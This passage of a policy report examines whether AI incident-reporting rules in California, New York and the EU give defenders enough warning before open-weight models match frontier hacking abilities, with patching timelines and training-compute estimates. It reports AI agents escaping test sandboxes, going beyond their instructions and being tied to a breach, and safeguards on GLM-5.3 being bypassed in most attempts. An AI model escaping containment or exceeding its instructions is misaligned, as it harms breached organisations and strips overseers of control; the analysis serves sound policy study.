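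Monitoring during training and testing addresses the discovery delay more directly. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the Medicare activity and alerted staff for urgent review. Its one piece of evidence is that, in the week before the October hearing, it warned the state government of New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but OpenAI described the case while defending its record, and it is unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from its discovery.

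Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI has since asked California to require such monitoring by law, arguing that the rules should go beyond reporting. OpenAI made the request on 21 August, at least nine days after its security team had documented the Medicare breach and 20 days before it told Australia. Better monitoring would have found the breach sooner, but by the time of the request, the problem was that OpenAI had not told Australia about a breach it had already found.

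### Cases that nobody has found

Six incidents are too few for a meaningful average, and they are not independent. OpenAI's search after the Hugging Face breach uncovered the Medicare incident, and Anthropic's review after the same breach probably uncovered its three. The discovery delays for these four therefore reflect how long before July the incidents happened more than how quickly the companies' ordinary monitoring worked. If Hugging Face had not noticed its attacker, or if the attack had come in October, the June breach might have stayed hidden for months longer.

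The most important missing cases are incidents that nobody has found. Leaving them out makes delays look shorter than they are, just as the open-weight lag can look too short when estimates leave out closed models that no open-weight model has matched yet. Researchers can list those models, but not the undiscovered incidents.

A company's silence about incidents is weak evidence that it has had none. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and warned that this did not mean other developers had no incidents. By September, cases at Meta and Google were also public, and the Gemini test had reportedly taken place two months before KQED's article.

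There is some bias in the other direction, toward long delays. The Medicare case drew a parliamentary inquiry and almost 100 pages of published correspondence because the long delay was itself a scandal, while an incident that a company caught and reported in an afternoon would attract little notice. OpenAI says its monitoring has improved since June, so future delays may be shorter than those of mid-2026. These effects probably do not outweigh the missing cases, because an incident that nobody detects cannot be reported at all.

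The mix of cases also matters for a comparison with open-weight models. Five of the six involve a developer's own agents or models going beyond their instructions, mostly during tests, where the developer has complete records and runs the agents on its own machines at its own expense. Criminals and spies use a model from outside, split their work across accounts and lie about its purpose. GTG-1002 is the only such case, and Anthropic's disclosure gives no firm start date from which to measure how long the group operated before anyone noticed.

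## Who receives the reports, and when do defenders learn of them?

Reports filed under these laws go to government offices, which may pass them to other parts of government but have no deadline for doing so. A hospital or software company that could use the warning has no right to see a report. California and New York must each publish an anonymised yearly summary, but it can come out long after open-weight models have caught up.

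### California: Cal OES may share, but need not

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), the part of Cal OES that deals with cyberattacks, runs the confidential portal for SB 53 reports. Cal OES must review every report a developer files, but the law sets no deadline for the review. Cal OES or the Attorney General may then send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the law. When they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

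That list leaves out local governments, other countries and all private companies. OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox in July 2026 through an unknown software flaw. The software's makers are best placed to fix such a flaw, but on a natural reading, Cal OES could not send them the report. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, Cal OES could have told the federal government, which could have told Australia, but neither would have had to do so.

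Cal OES can probably still issue a warning in its own words. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, so nobody can obtain one through a public records request, but the exemption doesn't forbid officials to discuss what they have learned. Cal-CSIC also had a duty before SB 53 to coordinate information sharing with local, state and federal agencies, according to the California Legislature's *AB 979* (2025).

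Cal OES has the contacts to alert defenders. Its California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC) works directly with the FBI, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and private security firms, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the Assembly hearing on 10 August, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). The state's public bodies can also join MS-ISAC, a network through which state and local governments share warnings about cyberattacks, for free, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A public water district could receive an alert that way, but the offer does not extend to private hospitals.

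On the day of the hearing, the Governor of California (2026) also announced an AI cyber defence programme for state agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The programme could become another channel for warnings.

More than seven months after SB 53 took effect, however, the procedures for using these channels were unfinished. Snow said that Cal-CSIC was still establishing standard operating procedures for convening the right agencies after a report of an extreme AI incident. A playbook for sharing information between cybersecurity and AI specialists was also still in development. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) listed how to triage AI incident information among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

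California restricts summaries of internal-use risk assessments more tightly than incident reports. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the provision on passing reports to other agencies does not mention them. These summaries can reveal a dangerous capability before a model is released, so the state may have the most difficulty sharing its earliest warnings.

### New York and the European Union

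New York gives its new office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, more freedom. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the office send incident reports to "other governmental entities". That phrase covers cities, other states and arguably foreign governments, so New York might be able to warn Australia directly. The section also lets the office pass on summaries of internal-use assessments.

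The office can consider the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with others. It "may consider" trade secrets and security, whereas California's officials must consider them. It must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General. But it has no duty to alert a cybersecurity agency or the victim, and the section does not authorize it to send the report itself to a private company. Any report it sends to another agency remains exempt from public disclosure.

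Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to information that model providers send to the AI Office. These rules protect trade secrets and public security, but they do not affect the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, so confidentiality need not prevent an alert. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if it has a suitable confidentiality arrangement with them.

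Neither article requires the AI Office to alert cybersecurity authorities or affected companies about an incident, or sets a deadline for a warning. A provider must report directly to national authorities where appropriate, so one country's officials could learn of the incident sooner. Officials elsewhere in the EU might still have to wait for the AI Office to act.

| | California | New York | EU, for general-purpose models |
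|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | Cal OES | New state office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Who else may receive the report | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | Other authorities, subject to confidentiality rules |
| Duty to alert victims or cybersecurity agencies | None in the reporting section | None in the reporting section | None in Articles 55 or 78 |
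| Deadline for passing a report on | None | None | None in Articles 55 or 78 |
| First yearly summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | None required by Article 55 |

### The yearly summaries can miss the whole lag

If Cal OES reviews an incident on 4 January 2027, it will be too late for the first summary, due on 1 January. The next summary is due 362 days after the review. That wait is about three times as long as a four-month open-weight lag and almost five months longer than a seven-month one. If reviews were spread evenly over the year, the average wait would be about six months.

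The bottling-plant case shows the same problem in New York. The developer's report was due by 4 March 2027, 303 days before the state's first summary.

The wait can also exceed a year, because each summary covers incidents the office has reviewed, not those it has received. If a developer files a report on 20 December 2027 and the office reviews it on 5 January 2028, the incident would first appear in the summary due on 1 January 2029, 378 days after the report.

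California sends its summary to the Legislature and the Governor. The summaries will presumably be public, because the state's page for tracking these reports to the Legislature, *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, has a space for a link to each one. The page lists none as filed so far.

Even a summary published promptly might not help defenders much. Both states must combine and anonymise the information, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. CalMatters noted shortly before SB 53 took effect that the public would not learn which models were involved. Few companies train models large enough for the law to cover, so even a description of the incident might identify the developer, and officials may have to keep it vague.

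New York's summary could be more useful, because its office may add any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could describe a new attack method without linking it to a particular report. Neither state's reporting section requires or prevents a separate bulletin earlier in the year.

### What confidentiality protects

A developer is likely to be more candid if its competitors and the lawyers suing it cannot read the report. Candor matters even though reporting is compulsory, because the state laws require only a short description of the incident. The developer decides whether to include most of the detail that would help an investigator.

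Secrecy can also keep dangerous information from attackers. A report may describe a jailbreak that still works or an unpatched software flaw. Nate Gleason, who leads infrastructure security work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the August hearing that the state should pay attention to what it makes public about critical infrastructure. He said AI makes it much easier to combine scattered facts into a sophisticated plan of attack.

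These are good reasons to withhold technical details until someone has fixed the problem, and perhaps to withhold the developer's name for longer, but they are weaker reasons to withhold the fact that a new kind of attack has succeeded. If a hospital learned that AI agents had broken into a company by combining several minor flaws, it could install its own security updates sooner. An attacker would learn much less from that fact than from the full report.

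Confidentiality harms defenders most when the developer has said nothing in public, because the report to the state may then be the only warning, and defenders outside government cannot read it. SB 53 does not prevent a company from publishing its own account, and if that account is good, the secrecy of the state's copy hardly matters.

### What public disclosure did in July 2026

Other developers can also act on a public warning. Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, told the August hearing that the publicity around OpenAI's announcement of 21 July led her company to check about 140,000 logs from its own hacking tests. In those logs, the company found the three incidents it disclosed on 30 July.

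A confidential report to Cal OES would probably not have prompted that search so quickly. SB 53 does not list other developers among the possible recipients, and the first anonymised summary was not due until 164 days after OpenAI's announcement. Cal OES could have alerted Anthropic informally, but only if it had recognised the wider problem and chosen to do so.

OpenAI also said at the hearing that it had begun sharing lessons about safe testing with the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models. The institutes can use these lessons in their own tests, whether or not a law requires a report.

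Voluntary disclosure is much less dependable than these examples suggest. According to CalMatters, a Stanford group that tracks AI transparency recently studied 13 companies and found that only three regularly reported incidents. Companies can also choose what to reveal. Mission Local reports that members of Congress had little success in demanding key records from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. California Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation, which may uncover more.

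Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, nevertheless told Snow that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than what the state would receive under SB 53. That is fair for the summer's incidents, since Cal OES did not think the law required a report on the most serious of them, but it is little guide to cases that companies have kept quiet.

### How many reports has anyone received?

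Cal OES does not appear to have published a count of the incident reports it has received. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had come through the portal. Snow did not give a number, and talked only about OpenAI's breach and his office's work with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information.

Snow had already acknowledged that the recent incidents came to light through voluntary disclosure rather than legally required reporting. This suggests that Cal OES had received no mandatory reports about them, though a developer could have reported other incidents. Snow also said Cal-CSIC had since briefed frontier developers on their obligations and planned more meetings.

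Bauer-Kahan's remark that it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with SB 53 is weak evidence that companies were hiding reportable incidents. She had just said that no company met the law's thresholds when it passed, so she may have been questioning whether the law applied to anyone yet.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer had reported an incident on time. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The reports are also confidential, so a journalist who uncovers an incident cannot check by requesting the developer's report.

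On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that include expanding incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). In December, KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported that he was preparing an order to help state agencies get ready for new AI safety laws.

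The European Commission has received at least one report, from OpenAI about the German website. New York's reporting requirement has not yet taken effect, so its office has received no mandatory reports.

The summary due from Cal OES on 1 January 2027 could give the first official figure for California, but a figure of zero would be hard to interpret because the law's definition is narrow.

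## How long does preparation take, and is enough time left?

If open-weight models take four months to catch up, a developer can meet a 15-day reporting deadline and still leave defenders only about a month before anyone can download an equally capable model. Organisations typically take longer than that, 43 days, to install an existing security fix on all their machines. If catching up takes seven months, the same report could leave about four months, which is enough for most patching but not for replacing old equipment or changing the law. Discovering the incident usually takes longer than reporting it, so a shorter deadline recovers little of the lost time.

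### Installing a fix

Software companies fix flaws by issuing patches, which their customers must then install. Verizon's large yearly study, the *Data Breach Investigations Report*, tracks how long this takes for flaws that attackers have already exploited. The median time to patch such a flaw fully was 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to SecurityWeek. Organisations fully patched only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% in 2024, so the 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws they finished patching. Flaws that nobody has exploited yet probably take longer to patch, because they seem less urgent.

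Qualys, a security company that analysed more than a billion patching records for the study, counts each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these cases in 2025 were still open four weeks after the American cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as exploited, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix. These figures look better than Verizon's because they include partial patching. An organisation that has patched 950 of its 1,000 affected computers has closed 95% of its cases but has not fully patched the flaw, and an intruder may need only one of the other 50.

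The median time defenders took to close a flaw after detecting it stayed at nine days, while the number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Abbasi argues that people cannot patch much faster than this and recommends automation, which Qualys promotes commercially. The growing workload is a bad sign for preparation, because AI models that find flaws faster will add to it.

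Attackers need much less time. According to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), they can now compromise systems within hours instead of months. A published patch can help them, because they can find the flaw by comparing the program's old and new versions. GLM-5.3 can already build attacks on Firefox this way, so for some flaws, once the patch comes out, defenders need to install it before someone uses an open-weight model to build an attack.

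Some of the delay is outside the customer's control. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a serious flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many web servers. Kernel developers fixed it in mid-October, but on 31 October the Linux distributors Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their own versions as vulnerable. One researcher found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw signs that somebody was already looking for them. But administrators could protect their servers before the patch arrived, either by switching off the affected feature with one command and restarting the services that used it, or by blocking the unusual traffic that an attack required.

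A CISA (2026) directive of 10 June requires American federal agencies to patch the most urgent flaws within three days. The deadline generally applies to flaws that attackers are already exploiting and can exploit automatically, and it assumes that a fix exists. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. This is a sensible use of scarce staff, but it does little to prepare agencies for attacks that have not started, because a flaw normally gets the three-day deadline only after an attack somewhere.

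Adopting the new priorities also takes longer than three days. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that vets cloud services for the American government, made its matching rules mandatory by 7 December, 180 days after CISA's directive. That is longer than an open-weight lag of four months, or 122 days.

### Finding flaws and writing the fixes

Those figures all assume that somebody has already found the flaw and written a patch. A new hacking model can expose thousands of flaws that nobody has found or patched, and the best evidence of how long it takes to deal with them comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model on 7 April 2026, and added about 150 more from June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These defenders did not need an incident report to start work, so they had nearly the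 whole lag before open-weight models catch up in which to prepare.

The project's first results, reported in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), were impressive for companies that could repair their own software. The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

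Progress was much slower in open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 flaws it rated as serious to the maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because it was still early in the 90 days that security researchers usually give developers before publishing a flaw. It also thought it was missing some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them. But in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and he objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Withholding details of an unpatched flaw is normal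 practice, but it prevents outsiders from checking how serious the flaw is.

By the autumn, Anthropic's public ledger did not yet show the expected surge in patches. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws on 8 September and 217 on 2 November. Findings rose from 26,153 to 37,966 over the same eight weeks.

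Those numbers make the project look worse than it was. The findings include minor flaws and false alarms, and Anthropic had made only 7,349 of them public. The ledger also evidently leaves out repairs partners made to their own products, since Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than the ledger lists. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed.

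Even if the true number of fixes is several times higher, people cannot check and repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. They also spend time on reports they end up rejecting. VulnCheck found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They had accepted six as minor vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed the other nine.

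OpenAI later ran into the same problem with an unreleased model that specialises in hacking. Hackaday reports that in a ten-day run in mid-October, the model produced 948 working attacks on Linux that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Over the same ten days, other contributors patched just over 100 flaws of this kind. At that rate, fixing 948 more would take about three months, even if nobody found any others.

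GLM-5.3's weights came out about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the two models are roughly equal at building exploits, that is how long open-weight models took to catch up. Large companies patched many of their own products in that time. But on 8 September, almost two weeks after the weights came out, Anthropic's ledger for open-source software still listed only 202 fixes.

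*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes what followed as the moment when AI's risks to cybersecurity began to materialise. Developers disclosed so many critical flaws in October that people called it "Black October", and emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert reads the strain as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into repairs. He may be right, but most of that effort came after the weights were public.

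### Measures that take months or years

Some equipment cannot be patched because its manufacturer no longer supports it. A hospital can disconnect an old scanner from the internet in an afternoon, but replacing it may have to wait for next year's budget. A month's warning is therefore enough time to disconnect the scanner, but replacement has to begin before anyone knows which AI model will be dangerous.

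Some biological defences also take much longer to prepare than others. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. A company that already does this could probably add a sequence to its list within days of a warning. Making every company screen is much slower. The US health department issued voluntary guidance for DNA suppliers in 2010 and took until 2023 to replace it with a broader version.

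Stockpiling is quick only while supplies are available. A health authority can order masks from a warehouse within days, but if every country orders at once, factories need months to expand. Vaccines take longer. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised a fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later, in December. The vaccine coalition CEPI leads an international effort to shorten this to 100 days. Even a 100-day timeline would not help much with a warning about an AI model, because vaccine developers can't design a vaccine until they know which organism to protect against.

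Nobody has published an estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up in biology, so it is impossible to say whether any of these measures could be completed in that time. The slow ones need to start well before an incident, however long the lag turns out to be.

| Preparation | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Switching off an exposed feature or disconnecting a machine | Hours to days |
| Fixing the most urgent flaws in US federal agencies | 3 days, if a fix exists |
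| Writing a patch for a serious open-source flaw | 2 weeks on average, once maintainers start |
| Installing a patch on every affected machine | 43 days (median) |
| Giving developers the customary time before publishing a flaw | 90 days |
| Moving US government cloud services to new patching rules | 180 days |
| Developing a vaccine against a new virus | Almost 11 months for Covid-19 |
| Replacing old equipment or making DNA screening compulsory | Often years |

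### Subtracting the delays

The time defenders have when a warning reaches them is:

time left = open-weight lag − (time from closed release to incident + discovery delay + reporting time + forwarding time)

Preparation is possible if the time left is at least as long as preparation takes. All the terms count equally, so a day saved on discovery helps as much as a day saved on reporting.

A reporting law can't shorten the time from release to the incident, which depends on how soon somebody misuses the model or the model acts outside its developer's control. Reporting time can be shorter than the reporting window if the developer files early. Forwarding time runs from the report until a warning reaches people who can act on it.

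If the incident happens during testing before the closed model's release, the first delay is negative, so subtracting it adds time. For example, if an agent breaks out of a test 30 days before release, and the developer finds out 45 days later and takes another 15 days to report it, the report arrives 30 days after release. With a four-month lag, defenders would have 92 days left, compared with 32 if the same incident had happened 30 days after release.

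A developer might respond to such an incident by postponing the model's release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but this would not necessarily give defenders more time. If open-weight developers are working independently, they will reach the same capability on the same date, and the measured lag will be shorter only because the closed model came out later. Postponement helps if those developers would have trained on the closed model's answers, because they have to wait for access.

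### What a shorter deadline gains

A 15-day reporting window takes up about 12% of a four-month lag (122 days) and 7% of a seven-month lag (213 days). A 72-hour window takes up about 2.5% and 1.4% of those lags. Judged by those shares alone, both deadlines look comfortably short.

Suppose an incident happens 30 days after a closed model's release. The developer discovers it 45 days later and reports it on the last day of a 15-day window, and the authority forwards the warning at once. Defenders receive it 90 days after the release. They then have 32 days left before open-weight models catch up if the lag is four months, and 123 days if it is seven. A 72-hour deadline would have given them 12 more days in either case, for totals of 44 and 135.

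Those 12 days could matter in the four-month case. The median time to patch a flaw fully is 43 days, so 32 days is too short and 44 is just long enough. But 44 days would also be too short if the authority took two days to forward the report, and many organisations take longer than the median to patch.

The 43-day figure also applies only if a patch is ready to install. If maintainers must first write one, which takes two weeks on average, and distributors take another two weeks to pass it on, as happened with the Linux flaw, the total is about 71 days. This is a rough estimate because it adds up typical times, but it is far more than 44 days and well under 123. Under these assumptions, choosing a 72-hour deadline over a 15-day one would not change whether defenders finish in time.

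The delay was longer in the Medicare breach. Counting from the American date of the breach, OpenAI took up to 55 days to find it and another 29 to tell the Australian government, a total of up to 84 days. With an 84-day delay, the warning about an incident 30 days after release would arrive on day 114. A four-month lag would leave eight days, less than the nine days organisations typically take between detecting a flaw and closing it on a single machine. A seven-month lag would leave 99 days.

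The example takes only the 84 days from the real breach, which involved an internal model and so had different timing relative to a release. With a 15-day deadline, OpenAI's report would have been due 70 days after the breach, 22 days before the shorter lag ended. A 72-hour deadline would have left 34 days. If the company had needed all 84 days to find the breach and then taken 15 more to report it, the warning would have arrived a week after the open-weight model.

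In the table below, every incident happens 30 days after the closed model's release, except the one in testing, which happens 30 days before the release. The authority forwards the report immediately unless the row gives another forwarding time. A negative number means the warning arrives after the open-weight model.

| Case | Day the warning arrives | Days left with a 122-day lag | Days left with a 213-day lag |
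|---|---|---|---|
| Found in 45 days, reported in 15 | 90 | 32 | 123 |
| Found in 45 days, reported in 3 | 78 | 44 | 135 |
| Medicare delay as it happened, 84 days | 114 | 8 | 99 |
| Medicare discovery delay of 55 days, reported in 15 | 100 | 22 | 113 |
| Medicare discovery delay of 55 days, reported in 3 | 88 | 34 | 125 |
| Incident in testing, found in 45 days, reported in 15 | 30 | 92 | 183 |
| Found in 45 days, reported in 15, forwarded after 182 | 272 | −150 | −59 |

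Of the delays a developer can control, the time taken to discover an incident has the largest effect. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face attack. If the developer in the hypothetical case had also taken nine days instead of 45, defenders would have gained 36 days, three times what the 72-hour deadline gives them. Anthropic may have taken as long as 120 days to find the earliest of its test incidents. With that delay and a four-month lag, the open-weight model would arrive before the developer knew it had something to report.

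Forwarding can take longer than all the other steps combined. The last row assumes that defenders hear of the incident only through a yearly summary, after an average wait of about six months. Shortening the deadline by 12 days would not help them, because the warning would still arrive weeks or months after the open-weight model.

The lag is also uncertain by 91 days, the difference between four months and seven. That is more than seven times the gain from the shorter deadline. A regulator that wants to know whether defenders have enough time would learn more from a better estimate of the lag than from whether a developer filed on day three or day 15.

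A warning that leaves too few days to finish preparing can still help, because partial preparation leaves attackers fewer targets. In 2025, organisations had closed 65% of cases within four weeks of a flaw's appearance on CISA's list. A month's notice could therefore let them deal with much of the danger, starting with the systems that attackers can reach from the internet. The comparison with 43 days shows whether the typical organisation can finish, so it does not measure this partial benefit.

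### A large advance may take longer to copy

These examples use lags of four and seven months, which come mostly from ordinary improvements in closed models. Open-weight models could take much longer to match an unusually large advance, which is also the kind most likely to cause a new type of incident. If so, the examples underestimate the time left in the cases that matter most.

Mythos Preview was the obvious candidate, at about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's hacking index. The 90% range for that lead was three to 13 months, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Adding seven months to the usual lag gives at least 11 months, or about 335 days. In the hypothetical case with a 15-day deadline, defenders would have 245 days left, enough for every listed preparation except a new vaccine and the measures that take years.

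Others expected open-weight developers to catch up much sooner. In June, Andrew Strait of AISI said open models might be only five to seven months behind. He warned that they would match Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber within months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

The shorter forecast was closer for building exploits. GLM-5.3 apparently took 143 days to catch up, which would leave defenders 53 days in the hypothetical case instead of 245. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, so the safeguards would not have given defenders much extra time.

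The evidence on hacking as a whole is weaker, because the closed models that GLM-5.3 matches in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* may not include Mythos Preview. The objection could still be right for abilities other than building exploits. Developers can train a model directly on exploits, which may be why the ability to build them spread so quickly.

AISI measured a longer lag for long attacks on whole networks than for short tasks, so the ability to carry out these attacks may spread more slowly. In December AISI reported another large advance in such attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without planting a route for attackers to find. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every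 time. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of almost 43 hours and $429 per successful attack.

The test had important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were there to respond, and a configuration error gave the models easier access than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but called it a significant step up and urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

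AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September. AISI published its result 89 days later, on 1 December. If the usual lag applies, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between early January and early April 2027, leaving defenders 33 to 124 days from AISI's announcement. Defenders would have almost the same time in the hypothetical case with a 15-day deadline, although here the warning came from a published test rather than a required incident report.

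If the advance takes longer to copy, defenders will have more time than that, but they may also have more to do. Mozilla's tenfold increase in discovered flaws came from the same advance that was supposed to delay open-weight developers, and someone has to check and repair each additional flaw. Defenders who plan for a four-month lag and get 11 months will have done some work early, but those who plan for 11 months and get less than five, as seems to have happened with exploits, may still have most of the patching to do when the weights are released.

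## Do the duties reach the developers of open-weight models?

The American state laws hardly reach these developers, because they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and probably none of the leading open-weight models took that many. One or two have probably passed the EU's threshold of 10^25. But even a developer that must report incidents will seldom have any to report, because it will seldom learn what people do with the copies they download.

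### California leaves followers out

Whether SB 53 covers a developer depends on how much computing the developer used, not on what its model can do. The Legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. It acknowledged that these companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need another law. An earlier version of the bill covered some foundation models below the threshold, but legislators removed that coverage to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for its hearing on 11 September 2025.

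The Act encourages only frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models, and does not require them to. OpenAI is a frontier developer, so the Act would encourage it to report a criminal attack on a hospital that used its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI estimates that training this model took 4.9 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the threshold. The Act does not encourage reports from companies whose largest model is below the threshold.

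### How much computing the open-weight leaders used

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used in training, but outsiders can estimate it by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, uses this rule and warns that the result is an estimate, not a measurement.

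*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and SemiAnalysis puts its training data at more than 32 trillion tokens. Together, these figures imply at least 9.4 × 10^24 operations, 6% short of the EU's threshold of 10^25, before counting any later training. Later training can add much more than that. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) gives Kimi K2 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which imply 3.0 × 10^24 operations, and Epoch's estimate for the later Kimi K2 Thinking is 40% higher. V4-Pro's total is therefore probably above the threshold.

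Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Its training would reach 10^25 operations with about 16 trillion tokens, barely more than Kimi K2 used, and 10^26 with about 160 trillion.

It is harder to tell whether the GLM models pass the EU's threshold. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the model has 40 billion active parameters, and Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* reports that it was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. Those figures imply that training took 6.8 × 10^24 operations. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, but it is unclear whether GLM-5 uses the same one. If it does, later training would have to add almost 50% more computing to pass the threshold.

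| Model | Estimated training operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | No estimate found | Probably | Very unlikely |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | At least 9.4 × 10^24, before later training | Probably | Very unlikely |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24, before later training | Probably not | Very unlikely |
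| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | No estimate found | Unclear | Probably not |
| Xiaomi's MiMo models | No estimate found | Unknown | Unknown |

Training computation is a poor guide to what a follower's model can do. Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a closed model from xAI, is 5.0 × 10^26 operations, about 86 times its estimate for Kimi K2.5. Yet the two score almost the same on Epoch's general index, at 147.43 and 148.22 respectively. If the estimates are right, California's threshold covers Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model that matched it less than seven months later.

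The EU's rules reach further. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some duties, but not models with systemic risk, so a developer whose model is above the threshold must file the same incident reports whether or not it publishes the weights. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities justify it, so the rules could still cover GLM-5.3.

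### Developers abroad and people who modify models

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. SB 53 does not require a developer to be based in California, but only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Only large frontier developers face penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The Attorney General would also need a court with jurisdiction over the company and a way to collect the money.

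The EU can fine foreign providers of such models and requires them to appoint a representative in the Union. This gives it some leverage over a company that wants European customers. A company that only posts weights online has less to lose, and Europeans could keep using copies they had already downloaded.

Governments can learn about a foreign model without its developer's help. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. But the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks does not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Testing a model also doesn't reveal how anyone has used it.

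The duties mostly don't apply to people who modify a released model either. SB 53 counts the computing used for both the original training and later modifications toward the frontier model threshold, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing the developer itself used. If one company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24, the resulting model passes the threshold, but on the natural reading neither company is a frontier developer.

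SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models modified with fine-tuning above a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. That threshold is about three times the estimated compute for V4-Pro's main training run, so someone who only removed a model's safeguards would have stayed far below it. The bill would also have required developers to take steps against misuse of their models by others. SB 53 imposes no such downstream liability, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

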